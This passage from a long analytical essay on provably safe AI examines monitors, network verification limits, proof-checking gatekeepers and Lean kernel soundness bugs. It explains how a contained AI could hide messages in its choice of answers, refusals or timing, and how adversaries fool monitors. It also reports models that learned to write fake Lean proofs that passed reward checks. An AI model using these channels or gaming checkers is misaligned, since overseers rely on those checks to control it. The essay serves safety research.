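Within those limits, the case for monitors is good. According to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry believed the craft could have landed safely even after the software mishandled the readings, if other checks had been in place. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reviews 186 articles on machines that combine software with physical parts, 34 of which used formal verification, monitoring or fallback designs. In one of the 34, Bansal and colleagues compare a neural network's output with that of a simpler detector that engineers can verify,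 and take corrective action when the two differ. The review concludes that several layers of protection work better than any single technique, and that uncertainty may never disappear entirely from systems that learn.

Monitors are weak against an adversary who knows what they measure. If a car tests its grip every kilometre, an attacker can pour oil on the road just after a test. An AI that understood its monitor could keep every measured quantity normal while harm built up elsewhere.

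### What advocates claim and what they concede

Ammann rules out chatbots because nobody could formally specify safety for natural language in general. She also excludes fields dominated by chaotic dynamics, and problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out.

Electricity demand shows how such averaging works. Suppose a million homes each have a 2-kilowatt heater that is on 10% of the time. Nobody can predict when one family will switch theirs on, but if the families act independently, total demand will almost always be between 198 and 202 megawatts. The model can therefore use the average, but only if the families do act independently. An attacker who took control of the heaters through the internet could switch them all on at once and raise demand to 2,000 megawatts. A grid that could supply that much at any moment would be safe but very expensive.

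Power grids are still the advocates' best case. Operators already plan for bad conditions instead of typical days, as *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out, and they have the measurements, alarms and protective equipment that a monitor needs. The same article finds different obstacles in other fields: delays and feedback in supply chains, interaction with other vehicles in transport, and the way one decision affects the next in healthcare. Dalrymple's list of suitable fields is supply chains, aerospace, the manufacture of biological medicines and power grids. He considers it fortunate that so much critical infrastructure poses well-defined problems.

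ARIA's longer list of targets includes epidemics, climate and the economy, but for these its 2026 programme thesis may shift the aim of verification "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check would show that the parts of a climate model do not contradict one another, which is useful to scientists but does not show whether the model is right. The programme has also chosen to start with cybersecurity. This avoids much of the model gap, since engineers can describe software exactly, but it postpones the test that critics care about.

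Dickson's second limitation therefore largely stands. The threats he has in mind, such as disinformation and new pathogens, mostly fall in areas that Ammann concedes or would approach only with a coarse filter. She answers that well-defended infrastructure would leave a hostile AI or a terrorist with fewer ways to cause a disaster. That is a reasonable hope about resilience, but it does not guarantee what a general AI will do.

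### Working models in 2026

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Nobody has yet built the large, connected models described in the 2024 paper. ARIA's Safeguarded AI page lists 22 theory projects, which together should produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing such models. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said the work was "all theory for now", though people had begun to implement it, and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027. It is also still an open question how anyone would know that a world model is good enough for a safety claim, as a 2026 post from the University of York makes clear.

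The working examples are small. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses a seven-by-seven grid with a forbidden block of nine squares in the middle. A controller has 16 steps to travel between opposite corners, and each move has a 16% chance of slipping. The safety software isn't given this figure and has to estimate the grid's behaviour from records of earlier runs. It then adds a shield that restricts the controller's moves, and calculates an upper limit on the chance of entering the forbidden block that holds whatever the controller does.

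Without the shield, the worst possible controller entered the block almost every time. With it, a controller trying to enter the block succeeded in 1% of 40,000 runs, while a competent controller and a random one never entered it. The calculated limit on the risk fell from 18.9% with 3,000 recorded runs to 2.3% with 120,000, which was still more than twice the true risk. The researchers also applied the method to an AI agent working in a closed-off file system.

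This guarantee holds against an adversary, and it improves with more data, as advocates hope. But the hostile controller could only choose moves, not make the squares more slippery than they had been in the recorded runs.

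## Checking the AI's outputs instead of the AI

The shield in the grid experiment worked without anyone examining the controller it restrained. Most advocates now want to handle general AI in much the same way, partly because few of them still hope to prove much about a large network's internals. They would leave the network unexplained, assume it may be hostile, and require proof about its outputs.

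### Why bounds on a network blow up

To prove a property of a neural network for a whole range of inputs, a verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each later value must lie. If the final range contains no dangerous outputs, the property holds.

Omohundro has illustrated the difficulty with the formula x − x, which is always 0, where x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the ranges and loses the fact that both numbers are the same. It therefore has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it puts the answer between −1 and 1.

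The error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds the two. The total is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. If a network kept taking sums and differences for 20 layers, the calculated range would be 1,024 times too wide. In the paper's experiments, using plain intervals for part of the calculation gave bounds that were still true but too wide to be of much use. They shifted by about 2.5 in one small network with four layers, and by about 750 in another with six.

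Better methods record how each result depends on the original inputs, or cut the inputs' ranges into pieces. If a verifier cuts the range of x into ten equal pieces and treats each separately, it finds that x − x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. But an image may have 150,528 pixel values, and cutting each range once produces a number of combinations with more than 45,000 digits. Good tools choose their cuts carefully, but for a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness. Anything they prove is true, but they often fail to reach a verdict.

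### The largest networks so far

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. The largest network in the 2026 round is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set in training (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tools must either prove that small changes to a picture's pixels cannot make the network mislabel it, or find a change that does. One test uses two vision transformers, which are built more like chatbots but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

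*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, while some open models now have a trillion. It certifies that GPT-2's first choice of next token (a word or part of one) stays the same under small disturbances. But the certificate relies on a safety factor that the researchers set by experiment, so it is weaker than a proof.

Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what current software verifiers can handle when they check a network as actual code, including the rounding.

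*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles models with 4 to 70 billion parameters by calculating bounds on the chance that a model's response to a single prompt is acceptable. It explores the possible responses, starting with the most probable, and a separate test, such as a program that looks for private data, passes or fails each finished response. If responses that account for 60% of the total probability have passed and responses that account for 5% have failed, the chance of an acceptable response must lie between 60% and 95%. Exploring more responses narrows this range.

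These bounds are sound, but each holds for only one prompt. Even with GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. The tool has also been better at proving danger than safety. For every model and task that Wadhwa and colleagues tried, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky.

None of these properties comes close to "will not help anyone make a pathogen". Omohundro accepts that bounding the behaviour of transformers is unlikely to be practical and gives this as the reason for checking outputs instead.

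### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think provable safety fails regardless of the network's size. They cite Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, imagine an inspector who can always tell whether a program will open a certain valve. Take any program that has nothing to do with the valve, and add a final instruction to open it. The new program opens the valve only if the original one finishes. The inspector could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

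Nobody can build an inspector that returns a correct verdict on every possible AI, but nobody needs one. A builder can make only programs that come with a proof, and a gate can reject all others, including some that are safe. The binary adder, for example, was proved correct despite Rice's theorem. If an AI writes new programs as it works, the same rule can apply to each of them before it runs.

This reply is sound, but the gate could still reject useful work. With neural networks, it would currently reject a lot. Ladner and colleagues include networks that researchers trained specifically to make proofs easier. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of these networks labels 84% correctly, and a verifier can prove for 66% that no tiny change to the pixels would make the label wrong. When the permitted changes are four times as large, the figures for a network of the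 same design are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these photographs correctly.

### Whether every safe system has a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro use a different theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem, to argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They infer from it that any safety property without a proof can be violated.

This is true for a computer with an exact description, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. The machine has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, and the completed list would be a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could write the list down. The argument about carries avoids such a list for the adder, but no theorem guarantees a shortcut for every safe system, so failing to find a proof doesn't mean that a violation exists.

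The argument is weaker still for systems that act in the world. The completeness theorem concerns statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow, and the axioms of a safety proof include the world model. If the roads in a town never freeze but the model leaves this out, nobody can prove that a car will always stop in time there, even if it always will. The lack of a proof shows only that a crash is possible under the model's assumptions.

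A real violation can also be too hard for an AI to find. For example, some guess will always match a random 128-bit key, but an AI that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to test them all.

Omohundro's more practical advice is to design complex systems to be provable, because they are rarely safe by accident. This is sensible, but it rests on engineering experience, and Gödel's theorem gives it no further support.

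### The gatekeeper, step by step

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, not because of how they run. Once a network has discovered a good algorithm, ordinary code can carry it out just as efficiently, and people can verify the code. They acknowledge that an AI may already have to be as capable as a person before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it might be too late.

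A gatekeeper avoids part of this difficulty, because the AI doesn't have to explain itself. It only has to return something that a simple program can check. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put to work inside a containment vessel. His example of a task is the design of a protective mask:

1. People state the problem in the language of the world model. They ask for a mask with a certain cost, weight and filtering efficiency.
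2. An untrusted AI works on the problem inside a sealed container, using any method it likes.
3. The AI returns a design, along with a formal proof that the design meets the requirements if the world model is right.
4. A small checker, which the AI did not write and cannot alter, goes through the proof. If any step fails, it rejects the design.
5. If every step holds, the design leaves the container. The proof stays behind, because a long proof would give the AI a great deal of room to hide a message.

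The AI's motives don't affect step 4. A hostile AI can submit a false proof, but the checker will reject it unless the checker has a bug.

The AI can still use neural networks to reason about the physical world. The equations for air flowing through a mask, for example, are short but very hard to solve. A network can propose a solution, and nobody has to trust the network because a proof can then establish how far that solution departs from the equations.

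The outputs that leave the container can even include neural networks, if each is small and does one job. The competition has long used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 neurons and five inputs, and engineers have written ten precise properties for them. In the original work, proving a property took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Proof is much more realistic for networks of this size than for the large AI that might design them.

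### Messages hidden in correct answers

A design can meet every requirement and still contain something nobody asked for, such as Dalrymple's example of a message engraved on the mask. The AI might instead choose, from thousands of acceptable designs, one with a weakness the specification doesn't cover.

If N different answers would pass the check, an AI can hide up to log2 N bits of information in its choice among them. The table gives this limit for several cases, counting eight bits per character of text.

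| What the AI is free to choose | Acceptable answers | What the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two mirror-image designs to submit | 2 | 1 bit |
| 40 measurements, each with 16 permitted values | 16^40 | 160 bits, or 20 characters |
| A million decimal digits in a design file | 10^1,000,000 | 3.3 million bits, or about 415,000 characters |
| Nothing, because only one answer passes | 1 | 0 bits |

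Twenty characters are enough for a password, and 415,000 would fill a short novel.

Dalrymple's remedy is to let only one answer pass. People would add a ranked list of criteria that they don't really care about. The AI must submit the smoothest mask that meets the requirements. If several are equally smooth, it must submit the one with the most uniform curvature, and so on through perhaps 50 tiebreakers. A mask and its mirror image would tie on both smoothness and curvature, so another tiebreaker has to choose between left and right. The AI must then prove that its design is the best and that no other design ties with it.

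The AI can still refuse to answer, so it can send people one bit of information per question by choosing whether to answer. Over 1,000 questions, it could send 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message. It could send more by varying how long it takes to respond. People could limit this by asking fewer questions and releasing every answer at a fixed time.

If the problem has a unique answer, an AI that knows of an error in the world model also can't choose a design that exploits it, because the problem already determines the design. But the search for a best answer can still produce a design that relies on the error. If people ask for the lightest mask and the model overestimates the strength of thin plastic, the winning design will probably be too thin.

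The greatest difficulty is proving that an answer is the best. Checking that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres is easy, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every other route, and 20 stops can be visited in more than two billion billion orders. Good algorithms avoid trying every order, but the proof is still much harder than showing that a route is good enough. Proving that a mask is the best possible, across every shape and material in the model, would be harder still.

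People also have to settle the tiebreakers without the AI's help. There are about 2^214 ways to rank 50 criteria. If each ranking led to a different design, an AI that chose the ranking could hide up to 214 bits, more than it could in the 40 measurements. If a full ranking is too demanding, Ammann would accept a limit on the AI's freedom instead. For example, if each of the 40 measurements had only two permitted values, the AI could hide only 40 bits, or five characters.

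### How many tasks have one right answer

Dalrymple sets two conditions for using a contained superintelligence. People must be able to reliably audit what counts as a hazard in the setting, and the problem must have a unique answer. A factory schedule, a chip layout or a piece of code with a complete specification might qualify, but a speech, a business strategy or a choice of research topic would not. Dalrymple calls the restriction severe and estimates that suitable tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

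Even in engineering, few problems are fully specified at the start. Clients often find out what they want by objecting to a draft. If engineers revise the requirements after seeing each of the AI's answers, those answers influence what they ask next. An AI that refused certain questions could also steer people towards others. The method therefore suits problems that people can state completely before they see an answer, and these are probably much rarer than problems whose answers they can check.

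### Backup controllers

The black-box simplex architecture requires a proof that a machine's backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. This is much easier than proving that the machine's whole plan is the best one, which would take too long for a machine that has to act continuously.

In the self-driving car example, the backup needs at most 52 metres to stop the car from 20 metres per second. The checker looks ahead every 0.2 seconds, and the car travels 4 metres between checks.

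- With an obstacle 60 metres ahead, two more steps under the AI's control would leave 52 metres. The backup could still stop the car, so the AI keeps control.
- One step later, the obstacle is 56 metres away. Two more steps would leave only 48 metres, which is too few. The AI gets one more step, and the backup then takes over with exactly 52 metres to go.

The checker needs only a proof covering the next 0.4 seconds of the AI's driving and another covering the backup's stop. It doesn't have to predict the whole journey or understand the AI's decision to keep going. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.

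Shorter horizons make each proof easier, but the next proof has to be finished sooner. If checking a plan takes a minute, each approved plan has to stay safe for at least a minute, or the backup will keep interrupting. The method also depends on harm showing up quickly in the model. A short check can show whether a car is able to stop, but a bad purchasing decision in a supply chain may not cause a shortage for months. A check of the next two steps would miss that shortage unless the model already treated low stocks as dangerous.

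A controller can also send far more hidden information than a mask designer can. If it chooses among 256 steering positions five times a second, it can send up to 144,000 bits an hour to anyone who watches the car. This matters little if the controller is a small program that contains only knowledge about driving, but it would be a serious weakness if the controller were a contained superintelligence.

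### Bengio's probabilistic guardrail

Even when safety can't be proved, it may be possible to estimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail based on such estimates in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an AI acts, a separate system assesses the action using many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a probability based on the evidence so far, and each predicts some chance that the action will cause harm.

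Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm under them is 0.01%, 5% and 10%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.56%, which is below a limit of 1%, so the action would be allowed. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is 10%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest chance of harm under any theory that remains plausible, and blocks the action.

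A guardrail can use probability theory to decide which theories to keep. If the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability of 1%, the chance that its probability ever falls below 0.01% as evidence comes in is at most 1%. A guardrail that considers every theory above 0.01% therefore has at least a 99% chance of always including the true one. This holds even if the AI's actions affect the evidence.

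The guarantee is attractive because nobody has to settle on one world model. But it fails if the true theory is not on the list. A long list will usually include some theory that predicts disaster, so the guardrail may block almost every action. For realistic problems, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the theorem doesn't cover its mistakes. An AI that proposed thousands of actions might find one whose risk the network had underestimated.

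Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a toy game in which an agent collects rewards but some choices cause an explosion, and they left a practical version as an open problem. In 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build an AI that makes predictions without having goals of its own and could serve as such a guardrail. This approach could cover areas such as medical advice, where no gatekeeper could demand a proof, but the assurance it provides would be only as reliable as the trained network behind it.

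### What does not fit through the gate

Ammann excludes chatbots because nobody can formally specify safety for natural language. Conversation also gives an AI many ways to hide messages. If a chatbot can choose between two acceptable words at each of 100 places in a reply, it could hide 100 bits of information there. And because replies are meant to influence the reader, a gate that blocked all influence would make the chatbot useless.

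Open-ended agency is nearly as difficult. An AI asked to run a business for a year has to negotiate, hire people and react to events that nobody listed in advance. There is no finished answer to check before it leaves the container, and a backup controller cannot take back an email that has already been sent. Omohundro holds that an AI that cannot supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. This safety rule is consistent, but it excludes much of what companies want from AI agents. A gatekeeper could still approve single steps, such as a payment below a fixed limit, but that would not guarantee that the steps are safe in combination.

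The gate also protects people only if the AI has no other way out. Dalrymple considers containment the easy part. He expects that engineers could build containers that would hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years, after which unknown physics might become a concern. He concedes that the highest level of computer security is not attainable today, but expects it within a few years because AI companies already need protection from spies.

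That is too optimistic on current evidence. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. These incidents show that skilled developers can believe a model is contained when it is not. The test environments were not built to contain a superintelligence, though, so the incidents don't show that containing one is impossible.

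Containment is also harder to achieve than the gate. The gate handles only short formal answers in a fixed format, while the container has to block every other way the AI could affect the outside world, including ways its designers never considered. If the container fails once, the AI can act without submitting a proof.

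## Whether the checker and the hardware can be trusted

A gatekeeper releases a hostile AI's design as soon as the checker accepts the proof, so one bug in the checker could let an unsafe design out. Advocates count on the checker being simple enough for people to get right. But in the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean, the proof assistant most widely used with AI, accept proofs of false statements.

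### What a checked proof relies on

For a proof about a working machine, the trusted base has five main parts:

- the kernel, which is the core of a proof assistant and checks every step of a proof
- the formal statement, which has to mean what people think it means
- the compiler, which turns a program's text into machine instructions, and the runtime, which manages memory while the program runs
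- the chip, which has to carry out those instructions correctly
- the match between the machine described in the proof and the machine in use

The kernel is the smallest and most trusted part of Lean, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025). A soundness bug is one that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

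*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a mathematics paper with a Lean proof, gives an unusually careful list of what readers must trust. Some of its calculations were so large that 25 small programs ran them outside Lean's kernel. Readers therefore have to trust Lean's compiler, its interpreter and an arithmetic library, as well as the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. An independent checker would have to accept the 25 results without verifying them. This shortcut is common, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that known compiler bugs have let people use it to prove false statements.

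Checking a proof, however many times, cannot correct a badly written statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of a famous conjecture about primes, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives examples in which an AI changed the meaning of a written argument while translating it into Lean.

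### Bugs in systems that had proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system coordinates several computers over a network. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

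All 16 bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, or the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, explains that the proofs relied on wrong assumptions about unverified parts, such as the operating system that sends the messages.

The study also supports advocates of provable safety, because the proofs worked where people had applied them. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols, the part the proofs covered, and found none, according to a passage quoted in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a post on a system-safety mailing list. A gatekeeper would also have code at its edges, including the code that hands the AI's file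 to the checker and the code that acts on the verdict.

Problems can also come from the software that a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified file-compression program with many unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program depended on and nobody had verified.

### The false Collatz proof

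The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false, and Lean accepted it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles one complicated kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. According to the release notice from Lean (2026), the exploit worked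 even against Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which is hostile to the whole enterprise, blames design blind spots that the two checkers shared. De Moura's account is more specific and more convincing. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel left out, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

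The critics' explanation does fit a flaw found a few weeks later, when both checkers turned out to contain the same mistake. The table lists the flaws that Lean's developers reported that summer.

| Release with the fix | Where the flaw was | Who found it | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Lean's kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Running the kernel separately from the untrusted file |
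| 28 July | Lean's kernel | Ramana Kumar, with an AI | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 10 August | Several places in Lean's kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Lean's kernel | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, a third checker |
| 21 August | Lean's runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Any checker not built on that runtime |

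Lean4lean would not have been a safe choice in July, because its developers had copied the part of the official kernel that contained the Collatz flaw. The August release also required a newer version of an outside arithmetic library because, according to Lean's notes, bugs in older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

The three flaws fixed on 21 August can be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input, so Lean's developers consider them dangerous only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source. A gatekeeper's purpose is to check such proofs. Until late August, an AI as good at finding bugs as OpenAI's models could have got any design through a gate that relied on Lean's kernel and nanoda together.

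### Training an AI against the checker

Lean is attractive to AI developers because it checks a model's proofs automatically. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and then adjusts it to make successful kinds of attempt more common. If success means that the checker accepted the proof, an attempt that exploits a flaw in the checker gets the same reward as a valid proof.

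The incentive to cheat is strongest on problems the model cannot solve, because training then rewards it only for cheating. In most software, a bug that only a bizarre input can trigger may do no harm for decades, but here training searches for such inputs and teaches the model to produce more of them.

This has already happened with flaws outside the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model whose developers checked that Lean could process each proof and that the theorem's wording had not changed. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, and it learned to write fake proofs that passed. The developers then built a tool that inspects each proof's structure for signs of cheating. When they trained with the repaired reward, the model wrote far fewer fakes and more valid proofs.

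*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an older bug in which one of Lean's commands could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. It recommends the strictest available checking whenever the result is used in training. A developer could also include statements known to be false among the training problems, since an accepted proof of one would reveal a flaw before the model learned to rely on it.

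A flawed reward can do lasting damage even if nobody uses the false proofs. If a developer trains a model until it can defeat both the checker and any other safeguards against cheating, the model may also be able to deceive people.

### A bet on 48 hours

In 2026 a formal-methods researcher and a Lean expert bet $256, payable to charity, on whether such a deception will succeed. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

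- It claims to settle a significant question, and it passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- It is wrong, and nobody discovers this for at least 48 hours.

The fault may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Both expect that people will find more soundness bugs and that AI systems will exploit them, but they disagree about whether this will fool experts for long.

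The researcher thinks they will. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to train models on theorem proving, and this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. The researcher, who has also worked in computer security, doubts that anyone can rule out every clever trick, and gives the example of rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory cells electrically. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff found all the flaws they reported by looking for them, or whether models came across some while trying to earn rewards.

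The Lean expert writes and reviews code that extends Lean, and knows many of the tricks firsthand. A file can change how Lean reads the rest of the text, but only by using unusual commands that reviewers can search for. Reviewers can also export a suspicious proof as plain data, which can't run code, and examine it with many tools. A hack that gets past one tool usually fails in another. When people wrote out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel. The expert worries more about a flaw buried in an enormous proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines, and admits having thought less about misleading statements.

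So far the evidence favours the expert. People who reviewed the Collatz proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. But they had reason to be suspicious, because the Collatz conjecture is a famous unsolved problem. A proof that a protective mask meets its requirements wouldn't raise the same suspicion, and a gatekeeper that acts on the checker's verdict doesn't wait two days for experts to look. If the expert wins the bet, it will show that people can expose a false proof when they have a reason to examine it. The gatekeeper could wait for human review on a few important decisions, but not on thousands of routine ones.

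### Making the checker harder to fool

Comparator's main defence is to have people, rather than the AI, write the theorem in a trusted file. The tool then processes the AI's file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It confirms that the exported theorem matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only approved axioms. The kernel checks the data in a separate process, where the AI's code can't interfere. This separation was enough to protect against the flaw fixed on 22 July. Lean's notes for 10 August list five soundness flaws and a possible sixth. Only two of them, including the Collatz flaw, affected people who used Comparator.

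Those two are the reason for adding more checkers. Lawrence Paulson was sceptical of this defence in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes OpenAI had found in the kernel by then. Independent checkers can therefore catch kernel errors, but the protection is incomplete because nanoda shared the August flaw.

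By October, Lean came with four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory contains none. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code, such as the missing check behind the Collatz proof, but not bugs in the compiler or runtime beneath it. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translated kernel, con-ron, follows the same method. A false proof would probably have to exploit bugs in two unrelated compilers or runtimes to get past both kernels.

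The extra checking takes little time for proofs of moderate size. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Some AI-written projects are now much larger, including one with more than 50 million lines. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of running outside kernels doesn't scale to them. When a checker can't keep up with an AI's output, people feel pressure to skip the check.

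People also have to use the defences they have. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

A gatekeeper could use a simpler checker than Lean's. Much of the trouble in Lean came from its rich language of definitions, which is convenient for mathematicians but requires the kernel to do a lot of work. The 350-line Metamath checker that Tegmark mentions has far fewer places where a bug could occur. Its proofs are longer, but that matters less if an AI writes them.

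### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Engineers can extend the chain of proof some way into the hardware. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a design with a Lean proof that the generated files match the specification. Lean could not check every later step because, in August 2026, no public tool could import into it general descriptions in Verilog, a common language for designing chips. Other software checked that the later descriptions matched one another, down to the list of logic gates and their connections. The three checkers in the chain gave conflicting results twice, and each conflict had to be tracked down before the results matched.

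A safety proof applies to a description of a machine, and Dickson's fifth limitation is that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches that description. Anyone can check a mathematical proof anywhere, but someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety would also need to know that its circuits match the design, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoor. Checking this might require taking the machine apart down to its smallest components, with the full designs to hand, and giving inspectors that much access would create new security risks. The problem is worse for chatbots, because the customer never sees the machine and can't tell what is running on it. Dickson concludes that any such proof would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

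Advocates answer with tamper-evident hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips with sensors that detect any attempt to open them and immediately erase the secret keys inside, and Dalrymple and colleagues include the idea among their examples. The keys matter because they make remote attestation possible, a way for a distant machine to show which program it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
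2. When the chip starts a program, it calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program.
3. A customer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The customer checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer. If somebody has tampered with the chip, it no longer has a key and can't sign.

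This answers part of Dickson's objection well. A customer can check remotely which program a chip is running, and the operator can't secretly substitute another. An operator might use one chip to pass this check and a different computer to do the work, but the customer can prevent this by encrypting every message so that only the checked chip can decrypt it.

The method moves trust to the chip's manufacturer instead of removing the need for it. A manufacturer could keep copies of the keys or build in a backdoor, and the keys can leak. In 2018, for example, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors.

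A fingerprint also covers only software. A self-driving car could show that it was running exactly the program in the proof even if its brake pads were too worn to slow it at the 5 metres per second squared that the proof assumed. Dickson is therefore right that physical guarantees need physical inspection, though the inspection need not be continuous. Mechanics check brakes at intervals, and a runtime monitor can measure them in between.

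The problem is less serious for a laboratory that builds its own gatekeeper than for outsiders who have to trust that laboratory. The laboratory can buy parts from several suppliers, run the same proof on different makes of chip and watch the machine day and night. Foreign governments and members of the public can't do any of this, so they need either attestation or an inspector they trust.

### What stays unproved

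Better engineering can remove most of the faults found in 2026, but it can't reduce the trusted base to nothing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on a safety proof also relies on the proof system being consistent, meaning free of contradictions, which the proof itself does not establish. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People can prove its consistency in a stronger system, but then they rely on the stronger system. Con-leche's proof, for example, assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof.

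There is a tiny chance that the logic behind a proof checker is inconsistent, since mathematicians have worked in standard set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. The hardware is a larger source of doubt because, as Fetzer argued in the 1980s, people can learn how a chip behaves only from experience. Repeating the check on different hardware can still make an undetected fault very unlikely.

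In the limit on total risk, a faulty trusted base adds a third term, τ:

P(harm) ≤ δ + ε + τ

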